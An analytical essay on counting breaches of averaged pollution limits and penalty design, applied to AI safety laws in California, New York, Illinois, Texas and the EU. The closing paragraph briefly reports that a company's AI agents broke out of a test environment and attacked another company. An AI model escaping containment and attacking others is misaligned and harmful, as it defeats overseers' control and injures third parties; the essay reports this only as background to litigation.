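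No plant controls its discharge that precisely, but one that wants to delay an expensive repair only has to count its breaches and run more carefully after the third. The best protection is to keep the firm liable for the early breaches, as the Clean Water Act does, and to use the pattern only to decide whom to pursue or how much to charge. A regulator could then recover penalties for the first three months once a fourth breach occurs. A firm that stops at three would still be liable, but it would face less risk than it should if officials rarely acted on those breaches.

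A regulator can defend leaving some breaches unpenalised as an allowance for chance only where the limit is meant to correct bad operation. Where the limit is meant to prevent harm that builds up, a breach caused by bad luck matters as much as one caused by carelessness, because the river receives the same phosphorus. Charging the plant for the excess every time, and fining it only when breaches form a pattern, would serve both purposes.

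Counting breaches can also be unfair when several share one cause. In April 2006 Rodeo reported 39.8 milligrams per litre as both its highest daily reading and its average for the month. That figure exceeded both limits, so it counted as two of the four breaches needed for the pattern trigger. In five other months, the daily result and monthly average were also identical and both exceeded their limits. The Smithfield courts accepted separate penalties for daily and monthly limits because the limits guard against different harms. That difference does not show that a firm has failed repeatedly, which is what a pattern trigger is supposed to detect.

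A fault that lasts for months is harder to excuse. If a pump breaks in March and the plant exceeds its averaged limit every month through June, the four breaches have one cause, but the operator had time to repair the pump. The later breaches are evidence about how the operator handled the repair, even if the breakdown was bad luck. This inference holds only if the operator knew about the first breach. Where laboratory results take weeks, a second month may be nearly over before the first month's result arrives, so a fair trigger might not count another breach until the operator has had the earlier result and a reasonable time to respond.

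California makes few allowances of this kind. A firm can avoid the minimum penalty by proving that war, a grave natural disaster or someone else's intentional act caused the violation, or that it happened while certain new biological treatment units were starting up. A broken pump does not qualify. Officials can also exempt a plant that follows an approved compliance schedule, which restores some of the discretion that the mandatory minimum was meant to remove.

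### What happened in California

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Water Pollution Crackdown Pays Off*, permit violations fell from a monthly average of 1,800 in 1999 to 874 in 2002, after the minimums took effect in 2000. But some firms had stopped discharging into waterways, and others had contested how often they had to file reports. A plant that reports less often can have fewer recorded violations without treating its waste any better.

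Officials also often failed to impose these mandatory penalties. In the early 2000s they penalised only about a quarter of eligible violations, and by 2007 more than 12,000 violations at over 450 facilities had gone without enforcement. The state began clearing the backlog in 2008, and *Do mandatory minimum penalties and penalty relief work?* (Treves, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses this change to test what happens when a penalty already required by law becomes likely in practice.

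They compared California's public sewage works with works in 33 other states, weighted to resemble California's before 2008. They found no evidence that enforcement reduced discharges of ammonia, solids or oxygen-consuming waste relative to the limits. Pathogens such as E. coli appeared to fall, but the change could have been chance (p = 0.12). Private firms' late reports dropped sharply after 2008, although the data did not allow a comparison with other states.

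This is probably because sending a report on time is cheap, so a $3,000 penalty is enough to make it worthwhile, whereas a new treatment system can cost millions. One operator told Treves and colleagues that "you can't do anything in wastewater for $3,000", and one city simply budgeted about $30,000 a year for fines.

The flat penalty has more effect when it accumulates. Pismo Beach, a city of about 8,000 people, was charged about $375,000 in minimum penalties between 2000 and 2005, and its mayor complained that money was being thrown away. The city paid for interim improvements and then finished a $14 million overhaul in 2006, after which violations fell. Paso Robles paid nearly $1 million over six penalties, but its violations rose from about 10 a year to more than 100. Much of its problem was salt from residents' water softeners, which the sewage works did not control, and local opposition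 to the cost delayed a plan to bring in softer water.

These cases suggest that repeated penalties can help when the firm has a remedy available, but they don't show that waiting for the fourth breach is better than penalising the first. The comparison with other states covers serious and repeated breaches together, so it can't isolate the effect of the trigger. It also leaves out private firms, which don't have to persuade voters before raising prices. It is better evidence about small, fixed penalties than about penalising patterns of breaches.

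The State Water Board's more recent *2024 Water Code Section 13385(o) Enforcement Report* (2024) shows that violations subject to minimum penalties have fallen by about 37% since 2010. They fell from 1,666 in 2023 to 1,428 in 2024. The report has no comparison group, so the penalties may not have caused the fall. The California Water Boards reported that the San Francisco Bay board settled 17 cases in the 2024/25 financial year at $3,000 per violation, the same amount as in 2000 despite inflation.

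Enforcement is behind again. By mid-December 2025, officials had taken some action on 47% of the 2024 violations and fully resolved 22%. The Six Flags Magic Mountain amusement park had 72 outstanding violations, which would carry a minimum penalty of $216,000.

Delay is especially damaging to a pattern trigger, because the firm is supposed to learn of its early breaches before it commits the expensive ones. One wastewater manager told Treves and colleagues that the regional board had waited about six years to notify his city of its violations, then sent all the notices at once. Rodeo received its order in July 2013, more than seven years after its first breach and nearly six years after it had stopped running the garage.

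## How each counting rule changes what firms do

A penalty affects a plant's daily decisions mainly through the marginal penalty, the extra amount the firm expects to pay for one more unit of pollution. A rule can allow a very large penalty for exceeding a monthly limit and still give the operator no reason to cut pollution for the rest of the month once a violation is certain.

### One more unit of pollution

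We again use a monthly average limit of 10, which gives a plant 300 unit-days to use in a 30-day month. To isolate the effect of the counting rule, we assume that regulators pursue every breach and that courts impose the full $25,000 for each day they count. The excess charge is still $10,000 per unit-day.

Suppose a plant runs at its daily maximum of 20 and has used all 300 unit-days by the end of day 15. It will breach the average unless it shuts down for the rest of the month. If it breaches, it pays $25,000 under single counting or $750,000 under every-day counting, whether it finishes the month at 301 or 600. Once it is over the limit, neither penalty gives it a reason to discharge less than 20 a day. Under an excess charge, finishing at 301 costs $10,000 and finishing at 600 costs $3 million.

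Now suppose a more careful plant has used 290 by the end of day 29. If it discharges 11 on the last day instead of 10, it owes $25,000 under single counting, $750,000 under every-day counting and $10,000 under the excess charge. Here both counting rules give it a stronger incentive to stay within the limit than the charge does, and the incentive under every-day counting is far out of proportion to one unit of pollution.

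These differences affect which breaches a plant has a financial reason to prevent. Suppose a plant expects to exceed the limit, and cutting its discharge costs $15,000 per unit-day. Under single counting, it pays to remove an excess of one unit-day but not of two, because removing two would cost more than the penalty. Under every-day counting, it pays to remove any excess of less than 50 unit-days, but above that the plant saves money by accepting the penalties. Under an excess charge, the decision doesn't depend on the size of the excess. It pays to remove all of it if the rate is above $15,000 per unit-day, and none of it if the rate is below.

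Operators rarely know their monthly total in advance, so they have to think in probabilities. Shimshack and Ward (2007), in *Enforcement and Over-Compliance*, a study of American paper mills, work out what one more unit of planned discharge adds to the expected penalty in each case:

fixed penalty: marginal penalty = penalty × probability density of the discharge at the limit

excess charge: marginal penalty = rate × probability of exceeding the limit

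The density is roughly the chance that one extra unit will push the plant over the limit. The table applies these formulas to a plant with five days left in the month. Its daily discharge varies independently around a mean of 10 units, with a standard deviation of 2, so its expected discharge for the rest of the month is 50 units.

| Used by day 25 | Expected total | Single counting | Every-day counting | Excess charge |
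|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 290 | $180 | $5,500 | $130 |
| 250 | 300 | $2,200 | $67,000 | $5,000 |
| 260 | 310 | $180 | $5,500 | $9,900 |
| 280 | 330 | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | $10,000 |

Under both counting rules, the incentive peaks when the plant is on the edge of a breach and then falls sharply. Under the excess charge, the incentive keeps rising until it reaches the full rate.

In practice, a judge's discretion over the penalty still gives a firm a reason to limit the damage if it expects to pay more for 600 than for 301. A fixed sum like Hill Petroleum's gives it no such reason, and neither does California's $3,000 minimum when officials charge only that.

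### Windows that do not reset

A fixed window also gives plants a reason to shift pollution from one month to the next. Suppose the careful plant has already used 290 units of its monthly limit and has 15 more to discharge on 30 June. If it can store five of them until after midnight, it avoids a $750,000 penalty under every-day counting, although the river still receives those five units a few hours later.

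A rolling window makes this trick nearly worthless, because delaying a discharge by a day removes it from only one 30-day total and adds it to another. Each morning the plant gets back only the units it discharged 30 days earlier, rather than a new allowance of 300.

A rolling window can also preserve the incentive to clean up after a breach. Suppose a plant has run at exactly 10 for months, discharges 20 one day, and then returns to 10. Its rolling average fails for 30 days. If a regulator counts each failing average once, the maximum penalty is $750,000. If the plant instead runs at 9 for the ten days after the breach, only ten averages fail and the maximum falls to $250,000. If it offsets the same ten units in two days by running at 5, only two averages fail and the maximum is $50,000. With a fixed window, a plant that can no longer meet the month's average gains nothing by recovering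 before the month ends.

### How likely a penalty is

The examples so far have assumed that enforcement is certain. In the standard economic account (Heyes, 1998), a firm that cares only about profit complies if complying costs no more than the penalty multiplied by the probability of having to pay it.

Suppose compliance costs a plant $15,000 a month. If the maximum penalty for a breached average is $25,000, the chance of a penalty must be at least 60% to make compliance worthwhile. Every-day counting raises the maximum to $750,000, so a 2% chance is enough. It can therefore make up for weak enforcement, provided that courts impose penalties close to the maximum.

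Multiplying the penalty by the number of days in the averaging period is a crude way to make up for breaches that go unpenalised. *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) gives the usual formula for a fine that makes firms take account of the harm they do, which is the harm divided by the probability of detection. If an act does $1,000 of harm and the authorities catch one offender in four, the fine should be $4,000. By this formula, multiplying a penalty by the 30 days in a month is right only if officials penalise about one breach in 30. For an annual average, they would have to penalise about one in 365.

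Breaches of discharge permits are often easy to detect because plants report their own averages, but it is much less certain that anyone will act on the reports. The 251 mills that Shimshack and Ward studied exceeded a limit for oxygen-consuming waste or suspended solids in nearly 600 plant-months over 14 years. State agencies imposed 39 fines connected with these breaches, averaging about $32,700. This is roughly $2,150 per plant-month in breach, excluding any court penalties. A treatment system costs far more, yet only about 1% of the mills were in violation in an average month.

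### Harrington's two groups

In *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, Harrington (1988) offered an explanation for this combination of small expected penalties and high compliance. He showed that a regulator with few inspectors and a low maximum fine can get more compliance by treating firms differently according to their records.

The regulator divides firms into a lenient group and a strict group. It rarely inspects firms in the lenient group and fines violators there little or nothing, but it moves any violator it catches into the strict group, where it inspects often and imposes high fines. A firm can leave the strict group only if an inspector finds it complying, and even then it may have to wait.

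In *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, Cason and Gangadharan (2006) give each firm in the lenient group a 20% chance of inspection and a fine of 50 if it fails, so violating costs 10 per period on average. In the strict group, the chance is 50% and the fine is 300, so violating costs an average of 150. Complying costs 200 per period in either group, so a firm that considers only the current period should violate in both.

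But a firm in the strict group also has to consider how to get out. Suppose a complying firm has a 90% chance of release when inspected, and firms discount costs by 10% per period. If the firm violates forever, it stays in the strict group and its total discounted cost is 1,500. If it complies until release, then violates in the lenient group until an inspector catches it again, the total is about 877. The firm therefore saves money by complying in the strict group, even though compliance costs 200 and the expected fine it avoids is only 150.

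Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, gives a general formula for the highest compliance cost that a firm in the strict group will accept. For Harrington's scheme it becomes:

highest cost = p₂F₂ + βp₂u(p₂F₂ − p₁F₁) ÷ (1 − β(1 − p₁))

p₁ and p₂ are the chances of inspection in the lenient and strict groups, F₁ and F₂ are the fines, u is the chance of release after a clean inspection, and β is the discount factor, 0.9 in this example. The term after the plus sign is the value of a chance to return to the lenient group. The highest cost here is 352.5, more than twice the expected fine. If the chance of release falls to 10%, the highest cost drops to 172.5, and a firm with a compliance cost of 200 goes back to violating. Making it harder to leave the strict group can therefore reduce compliance.

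Under this scheme, the firm in this example complies only while it is in the strict group, which is about 31% of the time. If the regulator instead spread the same number of inspections evenly and fined every violator 300, the expected fine would be about 88 and the firm would never comply. But as Friesen points out, the scheme offers no advantage to a regulator that wants full compliance. A firm that always complies never enters the strict group, so the expected fine in the lenient group has to exceed the cost of compliance on its own.

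Her own version of the scheme needs fewer inspections because it moves firms into the strict group at random and never inspects the lenient group, but it works only when compliance is fairly cheap relative to the maximum fine. A firm's record then affects when it leaves the strict group but not when it enters. This weakens any claim that counting past breaches is the most efficient way to choose targets, though a regulator might find it hard to justify treating a firm strictly when it had done nothing wrong.

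Harrington's result also depends on the regulator knowing firms' compliance costs. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, found that the result doesn't necessarily hold when firms differ and the regulator cannot observe their costs. *Regulatory Dealing* explains the same puzzle differently: an agency tolerates violations in some contexts in return for better compliance in others. If officials do this, a rule that forces them to penalise every fourth breach would leave them less to bargain with.

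Cason and Gangadharan tested the scheme on 114 Purdue University students, and it worked only in part. Each student made 61 decisions about whether to comply, with real money at stake, while the experimenters varied the cost of compliance and the chance of release. With the figures above, a student who minimised costs would never comply in the lenient group and always comply in the strict one. The actual compliance rates were 11% and 63%. Violations rose gradually as compliance became more expensive and release less likely, rather than in the sudden jumps the theory predicts. A regulator should probably expect firms to respond gradually too, and not set a penalty just above the level at which complying becomes cheaper than violating.

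### The price of a first breach

A pattern trigger works a little like Harrington's scheme, except that a firm usually leaves the strict group by letting old breaches expire. Suppose a regulator charges $25,000 for each breach after the third in any six consecutive months. A plant that exceeded its averaged limit in January, February and March would pay for a breach in April, May or June. If it had no breaches in those three months, January's breach would drop out of the count in July and another breach would be free. An operator who could choose the date would therefore schedule disruptive maintenance for July.

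Early breaches still have consequences, however. In *On Offense History and the Theory of Deterrence* (1998), Polinsky and Shavell study a two-period model in which a conviction in the first period raises the sanction for an offence in the second. The prospect of a record can therefore help deter a first offence, because the offender would face both the immediate sanction and a higher one for any later offence.

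How much it deters firms depends on how likely they are to offend again. Under the trigger just described, a January breach makes one more breach chargeable if at least three others follow in the next five months. The table shows the expected cost for three plants like those used earlier to test EPA's trigger. It assumes that breaches are independent from month to month, that there were none before January and that enforcement is certain.

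| Chance of a breach in any month | Chance of three or more in the next five months | Expected cost of a January breach |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | $29 |
| 31% | 18% | $4,400 |
| 76% | 91% | $22,700 |

The well-run plant can almost ignore an isolated breach, while the worst plant faces nearly the full $25,000 from the start. This is an advantage over single counting, which charges both plants the same for January. But it works only if a firm looks months ahead and believes that officials will still be enforcing the rule when the fourth breach comes.

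### What escalation does under the Clean Air Act

None of the studies discussed here isolates the effect of the counting rule by comparing similar firms under single and every-day counting. They test other parts of the argument, such as whether firms respond to escalating penalties, to fines on neighbouring firms and to gaps in monitoring.

The evidence on escalation comes from air pollution. EPA and state agencies classify a plant as complying, as a regular violator, or as a "high priority violator" if its violations are serious or repeated. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimate that without this escalation, pollution damage would be 164% higher if total fines stayed the same, and that fines would have to be 519% higher to keep damage at its current level.

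An earlier version of the paper, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2018), has slightly different main figures, 167% and 533%, and shows the calculations in detail. The data cover 107,705 industrial plants from 2007 to 2013.

| Status | Chance of an inspection in a quarter | Average fine per quarter | Chance of an investment in pollution control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complying | 8.5% | $40 | Not counted |
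| Regular violator | 23.4% | $610 | 4.9% |
| High priority violator | 39.6% | $8,050 | 17.5% |

These averages don't prove that escalation works, since the worst plants would attract more inspections and higher fines under almost any system. Blundell and colleagues therefore built a model in which each plant weighs the cost of an investment against the fines and scrutiny it would avoid. They used differences between regions and industries to estimate those costs. In the simplest version, an investment is as costly to a plant as $480,000 in fines, and each quarter in high-priority status is equivalent to a further fine of $10,900. They then used the model to simulate what plants would do if every violator faced the same fines.

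The 164% is a prediction about a system that no plant in the data experienced, and it depends heavily on how much plants differ. When the earlier version of the model gives every plant the same costs, removing escalation raises pollution damage by only about 21%. When costs vary, removing it raises the share of plants in high-priority status from 1.3% to 30% and increases damage by 167%. Plants surely do differ, so the larger figure is more believable, but its margin of error is wide. The comparison also removes the burden of high-priority status, including any harm to a plant's reputation, so fines alone don't account for the whole effect.

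Making the escalation steeper would achieve much less. In the model, doubling the fines for high-priority violators reduces pollution damage by less than 3%. A regulator that already charges more for repeated violations may gain little from raising those fines further.

Blundell and colleagues also compared escalation with fines proportional to the damage from a plant's extra pollution, which resemble an excess charge. Average fines would have to be 413% higher to hold total damage at its current level. Charging for the full damage would cut pollution damage by about 13% but raise fines to 182 times their current level.

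That comparison overstates the case against excess charges. A fine transfers money from a firm to the government, so a high total is a problem only if imposing fines has other drawbacks. It may well have them, since an agency would lose political support by closing plants over small infractions. But plants in the model decide only whether to invest, so the model leaves out the main advantage of an excess charge, which is that a plant already over its limit saves money with every unit it cuts.

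In an appendix, Blundell and colleagues use a simpler model to explain why escalation can work with fewer fines. A plant has one violation and can pay for a repair that may or may not succeed. If the regulator fines every outstanding violation, the plant is fined before it has a chance to make the repair, and the fine does nothing to encourage one. The regulator avoids that wasted fine if it waits and fines only plants with two violations. It does even better by fining only plants that had a violation and failed to invest. If the fine is high enough, every plant that the regulator wants to invest does so, and none is fined, even if its repair fails. When officials can't see whether a plant invested, they can count its violations instead.

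### Fines on other people's mills

Shimshack and Ward's evidence is more relevant to averaged limits because it uses monthly average discharges. They followed the 251 mills in 28 states from 1990 to 2004, with 1997 missing, and expressed each month's discharge as a share of the permitted amount. They then looked at what happened in the year after a state agency fined a different mill in the same state.

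Discharges fell by about 6% for oxygen-consuming waste and 8% for suspended solids. A simpler comparison of the years before and after a fine gave 5% and 10%. When the fines were reassigned to mills at random, to check that the timing was not a coincidence, the effect almost disappeared. Violations fell much more sharply than discharges. Shimshack and Ward, in *Enforcement and Environmental Compliance*, estimated that a state's violation rate fell by about two-thirds in the year after a fine.

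Most of these mills were already well within their limits. On average they discharged less than 40% of the permitted oxygen-consuming waste and about 30% of the permitted solids. Even mills in that range cut back further after a neighbour's fine, probably because discharges are erratic and a mill with a low average can still exceed its limit in a bad month. About half of all breaches for oxygen-consuming waste came from mills whose typical month was below half the limit. The treatment process also removes both pollutants together, and the cuts in solids seem to have been partly a side effect of efforts to control oxygen-consuming waste.

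A penalty for breaching an average can change behaviour long before any breach. A plant that fears a bad month will aim for a lower average every month. If courts use the full range, the penalty for a bad month is thirty times as large under every-day counting as under single counting, so the plant has more reason to keep a margin below the limit. Some of that margin may be wasteful, since the plant pays for treatment that the limit doesn't require.

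Shimshack and Ward tried assuming a flat fine for any breach and, separately, a fine that grows with the excess. For oxygen-consuming waste, both assumptions helped explain which mills responded most, so the results don't show whether mills behaved as though they faced a flat fine or one that grows. Monthly figures also don't show what a mill did in the last week of a month after using up its allowance.

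### Days without a monitor

Firms and governments can also respond to an averaged limit by changing what goes into the average. Under the Clean Air Act, some air monitors take a reading only once every six days, on a schedule known in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to show that air quality was significantly worse on the other five days. The gap came from brief cuts in pollution on monitored days, and was especially large in periods of high pollution, when the city was at greater risk of failing the standard. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped to organise the cuts.

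The timing fits the pattern in the marginal-penalty table, where a counting rule gives the strongest incentive to those close to the limit. But the effort went into the days that counted toward the average, so the average regulators saw made the air look cleaner than it was. A water permit that requires samples on fixed days creates the same opportunity.

Another option is to switch the monitor off. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou 2021, published in a journal in 2026) tested more than 1,300 American monitors for strategic shutdowns and found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 conference paper, looks at China, where outside firms run cities' air monitors. It reports that pollution fell noticeably around the time a city signed other contracts with the firm that ran its monitors.

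Shimshack and Ward found no sign of false reporting when they compared the mills' self-reported averages for periods with and without an inspector present. Mill employees who lie about discharges can go to prison, whereas the company pays the fine for a breach.

The counting rule determines how much a firm can save by losing a reading. The careful plant, with 290 units used and 11 to discharge on the last day, could save $10,000 under an excess charge, $25,000 under single counting and $750,000 under every-day counting. A regulator that adopts every-day counting therefore has the most reason to pay for unannounced sampling.

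## What AI laws and company commitments say about counting breaches

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that can penalise large AI developers for breaking their own published safety rules. Each law sets a maximum penalty per violation, but none defines a violation or has a rule for averages. If a developer promised to keep some type of failure below a given rate each quarter and exceeded that rate, a court would have even less guidance than Judge Merhige had in Gwaltney's case, because the Clean Water Act at least sets its penalties by the day.

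### Violations without a unit

California's SB 53 covers developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its framework, makes a false statement about it, or fails to publish a required document or report a serious incident. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity.

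California's penalty clause does not mention days, so Winter's argument from the words "per day" does not apply there. The most natural reading is that breaching a quarterly limit counts as one violation, and a judge could then use severity to set a higher penalty for a large excess than for a small one. But the maximum is only $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any developer with these duties, and building a safeguard may well cost more than the penalty.

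Lawmakers had considered much higher penalties. An earlier version of the bill had a maximum of $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes a previous bill with penalties of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $200 million in computing, the maximum for a first violation would have been $20 million. The state has less need to find several violations in one breach when the maximum grows with the size of the project. With a flat maximum of $1 million, its lawyers have a reason to look for a separate violation for each model, each quarter and each sentence of the framework that the developer broke.

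New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its penalty clause, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, sets a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each subsequent one. The original figures were $10 million and $30 million, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

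Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, sets the same two maximums, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The act takes effect in January 2027, but its text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, does not require developers to adopt and follow a framework until 1 January 2028.

A higher maximum for repeated violations is a mild form of pattern trigger, and it is a good reason not to count each day as a separate violation. If each day of a 90-day quarter counted, the first day would have a maximum penalty of $1 million, and the other 89 would be repeat violations with a maximum of $3 million each. A developer could then face up to $268 million for its first breach, which would remove almost all of the distinction between first-time and repeat violators.

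The Illinois act contains further evidence against counting every day. A developer that operates a frontier model without filing a required disclosure statement owes $1,000 for each day it fails to file. (AI Law Wiki reports the same daily sum in New York.) Legislators wrote a daily penalty into this part of the act but not into the part on frameworks.

It is less clear when a violation becomes "subsequent". Suppose a developer exceeds its own quarterly limit in all four quarters of a year.

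| What the court counts | Ceiling in California | Ceiling in New York or Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| One continuing failure | $1 million | $1 million |
| Each quarter | $4 million | $10 million |
| Each day | $365 million | $1.093 billion |

The $10 million figure assumes that a later breach is "subsequent" even if no court has ruled on the first one. If the higher maximum applies only after a judgment, the total maximum for the four quarters is $4 million in New York and Illinois too. That reading would give a developer fair warning before the maximum rises, but it would also keep the lower maximum for any breaches committed while the first case went through the courts, which could take years.

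Missed deadlines are easier to count than breaches of an average, but here too the penalties have no daily rate. A developer in California has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and one in Illinois has 72 hours from when it has good reason to believe that an incident occurred. Once a developer has missed the deadline, waiting another month does not raise the maximum penalty of $1 million, although a judge could treat the longer delay as more severe within that limit.

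### Days and people in Texas

The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since January 2026, sets a daily penalty as well as penalties for each violation. A court must impose $10,000 to $12,000 for each curable violation, $80,000 to $200,000 for each one that is not curable, and $2,000 to $40,000 for each day that a "continued violation" lasts.

The act does not define a violation or explain when one continues. If a court decided that a breached 90-day average had continued throughout the quarter, the daily penalties would total between $180,000 and $3.6 million. The lower figure matters most because a judge can't go below $2,000 a day under the Texas act. In a Clean Water Act case, a judge can offset a high count with a very small penalty for each day, as Lee did for Universal Tool. The Texas minimum recreates part of the problem Duhe faced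 in Hill Petroleum's case, though the amount per day is much lower.

The attorney general must also give a violator 60 days to cure the violation before suing. A developer can cure a failure to publish a document by publishing it, but it can't change the average for a quarter that has ended. A court could treat the breach as incurable, which would raise the minimum penalty from $10,000 to $80,000, or accept fixing the cause as a cure. The second reading fits the act better because a cure must include any internal policy changes needed to prevent further violations.

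This question may never arise, because most of the act's prohibitions depend on what the developer intended. For example, the act forbids building or deploying an AI system with intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group, and a worse outcome for that group isn't enough by itself to prove intent. A high failure rate would be, at most, evidence of intent. A developer also escapes liability for a violation it discovers through its own testing, whereas under the Clean Water Act, a plant's own monitoring reports are usually the main evidence against it. The Texas rule removes one reason to avoid measuring, but a developer that tests thoroughly may never be penalized for the violations it finds.

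The act's sponsor in the Texas House, Giovanni Capriglione, has suggested counting a violation for each person affected. He told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that if an insurer's AI tool wrongly refused cover to 5,000 homeowners, the insurer could be liable for each refusal. At the rates for incurable violations, the penalties would total between $400 million and $1 billion.

His example may not hold under the act, because a wrong refusal is not necessarily intentional and the ban on discrimination exempts insurers already subject to certain insurance laws. Robert Brown, a lawyer at Latham & Watkins, told IAPP that nobody yet knew how the attorney general would interpret the act. Capriglione also compared its penalties to those under Illinois's biometric privacy law, under which every scan of a person's face or fingerprint once counted as a violation. Illinois ended that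 in 2024, partly because the resulting sums had become so large.

Counting the people affected is even harder when the limit is an average. A limit on a failure rate permits some failures, so when a developer exceeds it, nobody can tell which people were affected by the excess failures.

### A share of turnover in Europe

The European Union's AI Act avoids much of the need to count breaches. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement when setting the fine. Article 99, which covers most other breaches of the act, also requires national authorities to consider duration and, where relevant, the number of people affected.

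Neither article defines a single infringement, sets a sum per day or mentions averages. Duration affects how much of the maximum a provider pays, but it does not raise the maximum. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million whether the breach lasted a week or a year. The €15 million figure matters only for providers with a turnover below €500 million. With a maximum that high, a regulator does not need to count a breached average as ninety separate daily breaches. The drawback is that a provider can't work out in advance how much an extra month in breach would add to its fine.

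The number of infringements still matters if each can carry its own fine. Article 83(3) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation caps the total fine at the maximum for the most serious breach when a firm breaks several provisions through "the same or linked processing operations". The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, says in its guidelines on calculating fines that operations are linked when they come from a single decision and are so close in context, place and time that an outside observer would see one course of conduct. Separate courses of conduct can lead to separate fines, each with its own maximum.

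The guidelines do not govern fines under the AI Act, but the Commission could reason in the same way. If one faulty safeguard kept a model over its limit for four quarters, that would be one course of conduct with one maximum fine, and the year-long breach would justify a larger fine within that maximum. Four unrelated faults in the same four quarters could lead to four fines. California's pattern trigger for water pollution has no test for a shared cause, so a single reading from Rodeo's garage could count as two of the four breaches. The drawback of such a test is that the parties would have to argue in every case about what caused the breach, and the developer holds most of the evidence.

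The table sets out what each law provides. None of the five has a rule for averages.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Treatment of a continuing breach |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | No daily penalty |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | No daily penalty for breaking a framework |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1,000 a day, but only for disclosure statements |
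| Texas | $12,000 or $200,000 per violation, depending on whether it is curable | $2,000 to $40,000 a day |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The higher of 3% of turnover or €15 million | Longer breaches justify larger fines under the same maximum |

### Where a rate could become a legal limit

None of the state laws sets a maximum failure rate, so an averaged limit would have to come from a developer's own framework. SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the developer defines thresholds for identifying capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Such a threshold is usually described in words. For example, a developer might ask whether its model can give expert help in making a biological weapon. The developer promises to apply certain safeguards once the model has that capability, and it doesn't average the answer over a quarter.

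A developer that released such a model without the promised safeguards would clearly have broken its framework. What counts as one breach would still be uncertain, because a court could count the decision to release the model, each version released or each day the model stayed available. But all of these have known dates, so the court would not have to assign an average to particular days.

California and Illinois also define catastrophic risk by single incidents rather than averages. A risk qualifies only if one incident could kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or destroy or damage property worth over $1 billion. Twenty incidents that each injured ten people would not qualify, although together they would injure 200. In Smith's terms, these laws protect against acute harm, as a daily maximum does, and largely leave out the chronic harm that monthly averages are meant to prevent.

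A rate makes more sense as a measure of how well a safeguard works. A developer could promise that its model will fulfill no more than a set share of dangerous requests, measured over a quarter. If that promise is in the developer's framework, the legal duty to follow the framework makes it a legal limit. A developer that promises only to maintain "strong safeguards" takes on much less legal risk, because the state would have to prove what "strong" means. These laws could discourage developers from committing to numbers, even though numbers would be more useful to the public.

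Developers also choose their own limit, averaging window and method of measurement, and can change them, whereas a regulator writes a factory's discharge permit and fixes its averaging window. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A developer that sees two months into a quarter that it will exceed its limit could publish a looser one before the quarter ends, and the act does not specify which limit would then apply. A rule like the Acid Rain Program's, which assesses the periods before and after a change separately, would stop a developer from using a late change to erase an excess that had already built up.

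A developer could also use its framework to promise a response instead of a result. If it promises to restrict a model within ten days of learning that the failure rate was too high, it breaches the framework by missing that deadline, not by exceeding the rate. A court could date that breach exactly without using any of the theories about averages. If the promise is weakly worded, though, the developer could keep it by doing very little, such as holding a meeting.

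From 2028, Illinois will require an independent auditor to report each year on whether a large developer has "substantially complied" with its duties, and to describe any material deviations. An auditor might decide that a developer averaging 1.01% in a quarter, against a limit of 1%, had substantially complied. The penalty clause doesn't include the word "substantially", so the attorney general could still sue, though a judge would probably give weight to the auditor's view when assessing severity. An annual audit could also reveal four quarterly breaches at once, long after the developer could have responded to the first.

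### Penalties for false assurances

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their frameworks. A developer that exceeded its quarterly limit and then publicly claimed to have met it could have committed two violations. Kravitch's objection to fining a firm twice for one illegal act would not apply, because exceeding the limit and lying about it are different acts. A statement made in good faith and on reasonable grounds is not a violation, so a developer that misreported because of an honest measurement error could be punished only for the breach.

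Consumer-protection law also covers promises that companies make outside their frameworks. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and is seeking up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that the company falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. By November, at least eight states were suing the company over harm to users, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

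California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after the company's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked another company. The title page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public-nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The state argues that OpenAI's assurances about safety and security were deceptive. OpenAI replied that it has since strengthened its safeguards and that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

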